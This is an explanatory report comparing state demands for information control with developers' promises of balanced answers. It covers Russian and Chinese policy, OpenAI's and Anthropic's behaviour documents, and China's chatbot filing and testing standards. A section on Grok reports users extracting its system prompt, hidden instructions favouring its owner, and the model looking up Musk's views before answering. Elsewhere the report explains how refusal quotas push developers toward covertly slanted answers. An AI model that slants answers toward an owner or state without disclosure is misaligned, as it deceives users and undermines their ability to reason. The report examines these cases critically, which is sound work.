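# State control of information and the epistemic autonomy of users: conflicting demands on AI assistants

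## What states and users each ask of an AI assistant

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them political questions, and the answer can depend on which assistant they ask. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a research lab concerned with the resilience of media, compared these three assistants on the question of how workers in China organise. According to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, DeepSeek's chatbot had more knowledge of the subject than Gemini or ChatGPT, and also suppressed it more aggressively.

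Some governments would consider that suppression proper behaviour. They hold that a nation must control the information and values that shape its citizens' thinking, and that this control extends to an assistant that millions of people consult. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, instead promise users balanced answers that leave them to reach their own conclusions. An assistant cannot satisfy both a government that wants a fact left out and a user who wants to know it.

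States and defenders of individual users can both object to AI models that covertly steer people. At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, Vladimir Putin warned that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users and so shapes their consciousness. Telyashev (2026) reported the warning for Russian state television in *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*. But Putin's remedy is a model trained on Russian values, which could steer its users just as covertly.

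### Cognitive sovereignty

Cognitive sovereignty, in the sense most relevant to this dispute, is the claim that a nation should control the influences that shape its thinking. Other writers use the term for something a person has, and a few use it for both.

Vladimir Nikishin, a legal scholar in Moscow, sets out the national version in detail in *Правовое обеспечение медиабезопасности и когнитивного суверенитета* (2024). He says a state's cognitive sovereignty has two sides. The state is independent of outside forces in every policy that affects what people know, which covers information, education, science, culture and law. It also sets its goals and makes its plans independently, and is safe from social and economic practices alien to its "civilisational code". One component, which he calls media security, bears directly on AI assistants. It means protecting the population's mental "immunity"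 against destructive influence from outside. His list of such influences includes recruitment into violent or self-destructive online communities and aggressive marketing, but also falsified history, discrediting content and propaganda for attitudes that contradict traditional Russian values. Most parents would want protection from the recruiters, but the last three items could cover a good deal of ordinary political disagreement. Nikishin asks for a balance between free speech and protection from its abuse, but throughout he treats cognitive sovereignty as belonging to the state.

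The individual version has a different origin. In 1986 the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote that people in modern societies were losing *Wissenssouveränität*, meaning that they could no longer tell by their own means what endangered them and had to rely on outside experts. Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, takes up Beck's term in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* and defines it as a person's ability and entitlement to understand, with reasonable accuracy, their surroundings and their place in them. His concern is opaque automated decisions, including those that governments make about welfare payments. He distinguishes the idea from "cognitive liberty", the right to control one's own mental processes. In seminar slides titled *Cognitive Sovereignty, Machine Learning and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave (2022) adds that it is neither autonomy nor digital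 sovereignty, and that it leaves room for reliance on experts. A citizen could hold this kind of sovereignty against the state, because an entitlement to understand one's surroundings is hard to reconcile with a ministry deciding which parts of them to show.

*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) tries to cover both states and users with the concept of cognitive sovereignty, defined as the ability of individuals, groups and nations to maintain autonomous thought and preserve their identity. Brcic argues that the more an assistant remembers about its users, the more useful it becomes and the harder it is to leave. Its operator can then nudge users or even alter their remembered preferences. Across a population, these nudges may shift votes and norms, giving a foreign owner leverage over a country. Brcic offers no measurements for these steps, and he leaves for future work how an assistant's value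 grows and how hard it is to switch.

For individuals, Brcic proposes opt-in consent, a right to delete, and memory that users own. Under the geopolitical heading, he proposes portable and auditable memory, domestic data centres and models, and alliances of smaller states. These remedies are consistent with each other as long as the threat comes from outside both the person and the nation, but they barely address a government that steers its own citizens. Brcic lists China's control of data flows through its firewall as an example of sovereign infrastructure, but does not discuss how the firewall affects the autonomous thought of the people behind it.

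*Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026), a paper largely about brain-computer interfaces, has the same gap. It defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity of "a state or individual" to protect neural processes from unauthorised outside modulation. The definition does not specify whose authorisation counts when state and citizen disagree.

No government appears to have put the phrase "cognitive sovereignty" into a legal text. Nikishin presented his 2024 article as the first comprehensive legal treatment of the concept, and AlgoSoc's *Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), which announced a lecture by Bygrave for November 2026, still asks whether the concept is missing from existing norms. The United States has legislated on a related term, "cognitive warfare", which its defence act for 2026 required the Department of War to define by 31 March. The deadline passed without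 a public definition, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026).

Governments and the scholars around them use other words:

- **Cyber sovereignty and information sovereignty.** The Chinese government announced its pursuit of cyber sovereignty in 2010, as Just Security recounts. Russian legal writers, Nikishin among them, discuss information sovereignty.
- **Ideological security.** Chinese scholars apply this term to generative AI; one of them is Yang, in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对*.
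- **Traditional values.** Russia's AI law of July 2026 requires a check against "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" for any model that seeks national or sovereign status, according to a summary on a Russian Linux users' site, *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026).

Putin came closest to the missing phrase, though only in a speech, when he spoke of the sovereignty of "our thinking" (quoted in Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях*, 2026). The difference in wording has practical effects, since "security" encourages officials to remove whatever they consider dangerous, while "values" encourages them to set a test that a model must pass.

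### Sovereign AI is a different thing

Sovereign AI is AI that a state owns, hosts or controls, though the term is used loosely. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" notion, in which every component is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) uses the softer notion, defining AI sovereignty by a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (2026), by Zhang and Chen of Fudan University in Shanghai, treats sovereign AI more broadly still, as a practice of state-led AI governance.

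None of these definitions requires control over what the assistant says. A government can pay for data centres, keep its citizens' records within its borders and train a model in a neglected language without dictating the model's political answers. A state with no model of its own can still order foreign companies to change their assistants' answers, or shut those companies out. China and Vietnam require chatbots from both foreign and domestic developers to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics, according to earlier research by the advocacy group Freedom House, cited by Just Security.

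Still, the two ideas easily merge. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a defensive aim of keeping the "mind" of the nation, meaning its data, language and cultural production, free from domination by external powers. *Sovereign AI* (2025) goes further, drawing on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci to argue that sovereignty also involves keeping control over dominant narratives and ideology. Thailand shows how a project could move from one aim to the other. Thai law heavily restricts criticism of the monarchy, and a state agency has released Pathumma, a model meant to understand Thai context and culture. Just Security expects such restrictions to end up in Thai AI systems. This is a forecast, but a developer who sets out to respect local law and culture would have little reason to leave them out.

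### Epistemic autonomy and balanced presentation

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs by their own reasoning, with access to relevant information and without hidden steering. It cannot mean working everything out alone, since nobody does that. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, reject that ideal and offer a graded account instead. On their account autonomy consists of four typical features, each of which comes in degrees:

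1. figuring things out oneself;
2. trusting others with good reason;
3. forming beliefs in a way that does not bypass one's own cognitive competences;
4. believing conscientiously.

Bracker and van Woudenberg give the example of Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. At nine years old she has minimal autonomy in using it because she cannot yet judge its corrections, but as a professional editor she keeps a high degree of autonomy with the same software. The effect of an AI system thus depends partly on its user's competence, and it seems to follow that a slanted answer about a war will do more harm to a schoolchild than to a historian of that war. Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people go on believing they are competent while they grow dependent on the tool.

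Their four features all concern how a person handles information. Where a government may withhold information, the definition must also include access to it, because someone can reason carefully and trust sensibly and still go wrong if the decisive fact never reaches them.

Balanced presentation means giving the main positions on a contested question fairly while stating settled facts as facts. It serves autonomy by giving users material to reason with and some ground for trusting the source, without bypassing their judgement. But balance is a property of the answer and autonomy a property of the person, so either can exist without the other. A user who copies out a scrupulously balanced summary without thinking has exercised little autonomy. One-sided material can leave room for a good deal of it, as when a reader knowingly consults a party newspaper and discounts for its politics, or a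 user asks an assistant for the best case for one side. Balance also requires someone to decide which questions are contested and which facts are settled, and governments and developers can disagree about that.

### Five places where a demand can take effect

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run these "open weights" outside the developer's service. A state's demand can apply to the weights or to the service around them, which determines whom it affects.

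| Place | What the demand changes | Can the user notice? | Does it travel with open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The material the model learns from | Hardly ever | Yes |
| Post-training | What the model learns to say and to decline | A refusal, yes; a slant, seldom | Yes, though further training can weaken it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's message | Seldom, unless the operator publishes them | No |
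| Service filter | Which questions and answers get through | Often, if a stock message appears | No |
| Blocked access | Whether people can reach the service at all | Yes | No, though a state can also block the download |

Training text is the hardest of these for a user to check. A model first learns by predicting a large body of text, and if accounts of some event are missing from it, the model will answer fluently from whatever remains. States can also add material. Antipov (2026), in *Суверенитет головного мозга. Россия намерена защитить сознание граждан от зарубежного ИИ*, reports that Putin asked public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more of their holdings for Russian models. This is harmless in itself, since a model that has learnt from more Russian sources should answer questions about Russia better, but it becomes a problem when the selection excludes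 one side.

In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward the kind they want. Control at this stage can train the model not to state information it still has. Gazzetta's result for DeepSeek is consistent with either this kind of training or a filter in the service. A chatbot can hardly suppress information it does not have, so the control was probably added after the initial training.

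System prompts and filters are quicker to change. An operator can rewrite a prompt in minutes and use different prompts in different countries, so that one model gives different answers to the same question. A filter is separate software that checks the question or the reply. Users can notice a filter when an answer disappears halfway through, but it can also remove a search result without any sign.

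Blocking limits which assistants people can use, which strengthens every other form of control, though it doesn't change the answers any assistant gives. Just Security reports that before the January 2025 election the government of Belarus ordered all websites hosted abroad to be blocked, and that a scientist on Iran's national AI platform said its designers meant it to work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet.

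The last column of the table matters to anyone who tests these systems, because a researcher who runs open weights on a private machine and a colleague who uses the company's app may get different answers, even if both report them correctly. Control in the weights also affects users in other countries. A person in Nairobi or Lisbon who downloads a model gets the effects of a demand that their own government never made.

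### Four questions to ask of each case

Demands on assistants range from a ban on insulting a head of state to a duty to label propaganda. They are easier to classify with four questions than with the label "censorship."

A state may demand that an AI assistant stay silent on a topic, give a particular account of it, or only add a warning or label. A prescribed account is usually worse for the user's reasoning than silence, because it replaces what is withheld with the state's own version.

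Each demand takes effect in one or more of the five places above, and the location determines how far the effect spreads and how easily anyone can undo it.

**Does the assistant tell the user what it is doing?** In a refusal, the assistant says that it will not answer or help. In a deflection, it withholds help without saying so, for instance by pointing to official channels. In a slanted answer, it responds but omits or reframes facts to favour one party. After a refusal, the user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. By giving a slanted answer, the assistant exploits the trust that Bracker and van Woudenberg count as part of autonomy, because the user's reasons for trusting it no longer hold and the user cannot see this.

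**Can the user get the information another way?** Much depends on whether users can still reach other assistants, newspapers and websites. According to Antipov, Putin proposed in his November speech that every mobile operating system in Russia offer a choice between foreign and domestic assistants, which would help keep alternatives available. But an available alternative can still be a poor substitute. In Gazzetta's comparison, Gemini and ChatGPT suppressed less than DeepSeek but had less information about Chinese workers to offer.

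## What OpenAI and Anthropic promise users

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its own a constitution. Both companies use these documents in post-training, so when they promise balance, they also try to train their models to provide it. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

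### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec in May 2024 and the eighth on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The newest edition groups the rules under five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI treats the first value as the foundation because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models now take more consequential actions and meet situations their instructions don't cover, so they have to understand what people intend.

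A model that infers the intention behind a user's words could end up making the user's decisions. In a passage quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. The model may point out a consequence that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually choose as the user's actual choice.

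Every rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level beats a lower one.

| Level | Who can lift a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, by any message in a conversation | Cooperate with human oversight, correction and shutdown |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Developers, meaning the companies that build on OpenAI's models | A company's instructions for its own chatbot |
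| User | Users and developers, if they do so explicitly | Take an objective point of view |
| Guideline | Users and developers, even by implication | Treat no topic as off limits |

The last two examples come from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. OpenAI outranks everyone else in this scheme because only OpenAI writes the Root rules and can send system messages. *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends the arrangement on grounds of intellectual freedom, arguing that if OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions that were good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everybody. That is a fair point against models that moralise, but it leaves open what happens when OpenAI or a developer wants the model's answers to be slanted.

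The objective point of view rule is much older than the five values. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists it among the defaults of the first edition, along with "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Under the October 2025 edition, the model should rely on evidence for factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should lay out laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Where a topic has several sides, it should give the strongest argument for each. By then OpenAI also allowed persuasion on request, so a user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get an argument for taxes.

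The 2026 revision keeps the rule and limits one way around it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This matters more now that assistants remember earlier conversations. A model that has inferred which party a user supports could otherwise, over months, start giving answers that favour that party. The model should also make the assumptions it draws from memory visible and easy to correct, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026), so that personalisation does not steer users without telling them.

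Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", the October 2025 edition lists forms of steering that the model must avoid, including concealing relevant facts, emphasising or omitting viewpoints selectively, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The list is close to what censoring governments ask for. But the rule only forbids the model to pursue an agenda "of its own", and OpenAI's examples show that a developer can still give it one. If a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it should do so. OpenAI notes that the user may not know that anyone has changed the default.

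OpenAI also has a rule about refusing to discuss polarising events. It argues that such a refusal is itself an agenda, because it endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The good answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and adds that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations. In the first, the model says that the subject is beyond its scope. In the second, it describes the square's monuments and parades, as a tourist brochure would. The second answer, which is slanted, is the worse of the two. The rule is only a guideline, the weakest level of rule, so context alone can override it.

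### What is new on human agency

In the October 2026 edition, the material on human agency bears most directly on autonomy. Under a new principle, the model should strengthen people's ability to understand their situation, make judgements and act. If a user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose. It should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

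In one of OpenAI's examples, reported by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. Ordering the cake at once and flatly refusing are both violations.

These rules are sensible for requests about cakes, and perhaps about careers. They protect a person's choices from an overbearing assistant, but they do little for someone who lacks a fact because a third party wanted it left out. That person has to rely on the older rules on objectivity and omission, which have changed little. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about hard cases. The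 cake example fits his complaint, since few people would defend either of the rejected replies.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution in January 2026. It mostly describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains the company's reasons, hoping Claude will judge well in cases no rule covers, whereas OpenAI mostly writes rules. The order of authority is similar to OpenAI's, with Anthropic first, then operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then users.

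Anthropic's constitution treats the loss of human epistemic autonomy as a harm in its own right. Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. As a test, it says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. A slanted answer fails this test almost by definition, because it loses its effect once the reader knows about the slant.

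Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably depend on sources they cannot check, such as doctors and encyclopaedias, as long as the source is reliable and their trust would fall if it stopped being so. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe nearly the same thing in their second feature of autonomy, trusting others with good reason.

Anthropic also urges caution because Claude talks with enormous numbers of people and every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copies tend to make the same choices and their mistakes compound. This reason doesn't apply to an individual journalist or teacher. A bias in a widely used model reaches millions of private conversations, where nobody else is present to object, while a biased newspaper columnist is one voice among many.

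Anthropic compares Claude's role in political discussions to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides and keeps personal opinions out of the work. It says Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and be able to argue for a view in words its holders would accept. When asked for its own opinion on a divisive issue, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's sample reply to a similar question is that the model has no opinions on the matter.

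### Three points of comparison

Both companies let operators, the businesses that build on their models, turn off balance. Anthropic's example is a debate-practice app that needs one-sided speeches. The companies differ more on what users must be told. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer wants to hide that its bot runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply is that the bot isn't sure. Anthropic lets an operator keep the underlying model confidential, but Claude may not directly deny being Claude. Anthropic's operators can also order a refusal but not a deflection, as this report uses those terms, because Claude must always tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere.

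OpenAI relies partly on competition. It gives developers wide latitude because it believes that those who restrict their users too much will lose them in an open market. This is plausible for shopping assistants, but much less so where a government has blocked the competitors.

**Local law.** OpenAI's Root rules are partly meant to stop models from contributing to violations of law, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". Objectivity is three levels lower in the order of authority, so if a country made it illegal to state some fact, the law would seem to take precedence. OpenAI does promise to be open about significant changes to ChatGPT made because of local laws. Anthropic names the rule of law as one of many values for Claude to weigh, but wants Claude's conscience to act as a backstop if the law comes to permit something terrible.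 It judges whether power is legitimate by how someone gained it, whether anything can check it and whether its holder acts openly. A censorship order could fail all three tests. But the constitution contains no procedure for such an order, and a company facing a fine or a ban would decide how to respond before Claude had a chance to weigh the order.

Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced answers only on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people dislike it. OpenAI's 2025 text takes a similar position on science and makes a moral exception to balance, under which the model should state that genocide and slavery are wrong. The model should also acknowledge settled facts when a user asks for one-sided writing. OpenAI's sample essay praising Stalin's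 leadership, for example, mentions that his regime killed millions.

Under OpenAI's rule, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". This could cause trouble in a country where the state controls television, because an official falsehood may be very widely accepted there and OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts. Anthropic's wording avoids this by referring to informed people, though somebody still has to decide who is informed.

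### How the companies measure themselves

Both companies published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025, a few months after a US order on neutrality in the models that federal agencies buy. They have since replaced the models they tested, so the test designs are now more interesting than the scores.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against the same policy. A model loses marks if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few cursory lines for the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the replies to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics and scored them for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals.

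Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, so a model can score high on even-handedness and still leave opposing views out of most replies.

Using a Claude model to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. To check for bias, Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, and it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual cases. Human raters agreed with one another on 85%. Simple favouritism is therefore unlikely, though two models trained on similar text may miss the same problems.

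OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests something slightly different, namely whether a loaded question pulls the model off balance. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question running from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. A GPT-5 model scores the replies from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying it;
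- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing without good reason.

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and strongly liberal wording had a larger effect than strongly conservative wording. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, code and homework, and the total includes those replies, so the rate among political replies would be more informative.

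Both tests assess single replies rather than long conversations. They also centre on American politics, so they would reveal little about how a model handles the disputes that matter to censoring governments. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans fairly and still give no information about Tiananmen Square. Comparing answers about two sides also cannot detect a fact that the model omits from both.

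### When the developer is the source of the slant

So far this section has described developers as protecting users from slant that governments or client businesses might introduce. The pressure can also come from inside the company, as with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Musk has promoted Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to rivals he considers politically biased.

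In February 2025 users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted, into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

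Publication let outsiders see a new instruction in early July for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised. It attributed the episode to a code change, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

After Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requesting a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so, so publishing the prompt would not have revealed the problem.

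xAI's explanation was that the model, asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. It changed the prompt to require independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If the explanation is right, nobody had ordered the slant. The model had picked up the idea that its owner's views were the ones to give, and users learned of it only because the interface displayed the searches.

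The OpenAI and Anthropic documents contain some protection against this. OpenAI's 2025 edition requires the model to write a critique of OpenAI when asked, and Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help even Anthropic gain power illegitimately. But each company writes its own document, trains the model on it and can revise it. Outsiders can hold a company to a published rule and compare editions, as Mowshowitz did. This is harder with unpublished instructions, and a bias score from one week is no evidence about a prompt edited the next. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test in November, four months after it had searched for Musk's opinions. Later that month, users found Grok ranking Musk above leading athletes for fitness and above famous thinkers for intellect, which Musk attributed to adversarial prompting.

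## China's legal requirements for chatbot answers

In China, the state writes the rules for chatbots that serve the public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic write their own rules for their models and can revise them. Companies in China must test their models against the state's rules before launch. The country had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026).

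### The Interim Measures of 2023

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued it with six other government bodies in July 2023, and it took effect that August. AGORA (2023) provides an English translation.

Article 4 obliges providers and users alike to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony. The article also bans content that the law prohibits, and gives examples:

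- calls to subvert state power or bring down the socialist system;
- threats to the country's security or interests, and damage to its image;
- calls for separatism, and anything that weakens national unity or social stability;
- promotion of terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- violence and obscenity;
- false and harmful information.

The English translation omits the verb "generate" from this rule. In the Chinese text of the Measures, services "must not generate" (不得生成) such content, so the ban covers what the chatbot writes as well as what users do with it.

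Only the last item depends on whether a statement is false. An accurate account of a famine or a failed policy can harm the nation's image, and the article contains no exception for accurate statements.

Under Article 9, a provider is responsible for its chatbot's replies as the producer of that content, so it can't blame the software. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model with further training, and report to the authorities. The article also requires the provider to warn users who do something illegal with the service, limit their access or cut them off, and to keep records and report them. These measures give people a reason not to ask about a banned movement, regardless of how the chatbot would answer.

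The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, reads this exemption as covering research and internal use. The Measures therefore don't require a Chinese developer to censor a product it sells only in Brazil. But training one model is cheaper than training two, so users outside China may still get a model trained to follow Chinese rules.

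If a service from abroad doesn't comply, Article 20 lets the regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which can include blocking.

### Filing before launch

Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. An April 2023 draft would have required the assessment for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but it very likely still covers a general-purpose chatbot open to the public.

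A company files with the national regulator if it has its own model, and registers with the regulator's local office if its app only calls a model already on file. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Foreign companies can also file. Apple's AI service completed a filing in November 2026 that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the news site Yicai.

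Each app must show users the name of its underlying model and the filing or registration number. Users can therefore identify the model, but they cannot tell from these details what information it was trained to omit.

A company that files also submits a report on its safety assessment. The rules for the assessment are in TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee released in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the assessment itself, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part. The document also requires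 a company that builds on someone else's base model to choose one that the regulator has on file, which rules out most foreign models for public services.

### How a duty to uphold values becomes a test

TC260-003 turned the requirement to "uphold the core socialist values", which an engineer cannot measure, into lists, samples and percentages. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over most of them on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is CSET's English translation of the standard. A research institute of the police ministry helped draft the standard, as did several companies whose models have to pass it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

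Both documents divide the dangers into 31 types. Eight come under the core socialist values and nearly repeat the list in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Only three of the 31 are plainly political: subversion, national security and image, and separatism and unity. CSET notes that many of the risks are widely recognised internationally, but that the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

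The controls in TC260-003 begin with the training text. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a company checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected. In the final check, people read at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be clean, and software scans at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must be clean. TC260-003 also bars companies from training on information that China blocks under its internet laws.

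The standard also requires at least 90% of the model's replies to test questions to be free of all 31 risks. It defines these replies as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company whose model fails has to change the model rather than add a filter. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that staff have labelled for safety. This may be the most important clause for people outside China, because anyone who downloads the model also gets the restrictions in its weights.

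Providers must still screen what users type and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets providers set and announce their own. Commercial assistants that run on the user's own device are also filtered. The standard requires software on the device to check replies against a keyword list, update the list whenever the device goes online and keep safety logs.

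Companies prepare four sets of material for the assessment. The minimum sizes and pass marks are the same in both documents.

| Material | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | None of its own; companies use it for checking |
| Questions that test the content of replies | 2,000 | At least 90% of replies clean, from 1,000 or more questions |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% of 300 or more |
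| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | Refuses at most 5% of 300 or more |

The keyword library needs at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks under the core values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies should update it weekly.

In TC260-003, the pass marks are requirements, while the sizes are recommendations that don't affect the overall result. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, as its entry in the catalogue *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) shows. Its main text contains the 90% mark and the duty to refuse some questions and answer the rest, but the sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models. But the standard exists to support filing, so a company that needs a filing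 number would take a risk by ignoring the published pass marks.

### Why a silent model fails

Suppose a company writes 500 questions that its model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse, and an assessor draws 300 at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 285 questions from the first bank and may refuse at most 15 from the second. A model that refuses every question or answers every question will therefore fail on one of the banks.

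The bank of questions the model must not refuse has to cover political subjects, with at least 20 questions on each of a list that includes China's system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs (people the state honours for dying in its service). Many of these questions could be harmless, but one might ask how China chooses its leaders. If the model declines to answer, it uses up one of the 15 refusals it is allowed. If it replies that the elections are a sham, an assessor can mark the reply as harming the nation's image. The company's safest course is to train the model to describe the official procedure and leave out the criticism. The user then gets a fluent answer, and the rules don't require the assistant to mention that the law excluded other answers.

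The second bank reduces refusals, which helps users who ask about nonpolitical topics such as geography or cooking. On political questions, it encourages developers to replace refusals with slanted answers, and users are less likely to notice a slant than a refusal.

The refusal test is also stricter about politics than the 90% mark. At the minimum sizes, the bank of content questions needs only 50 on each of the three political risks, or 150 out of 2,000. A model could give a forbidden reply to all 150 and still meet the 90% mark, with clean replies to 92.5% of the bank. The bank of questions the model must refuse needs at least 60 out of 500 on the same three risks. A model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88% of the bank and fail.

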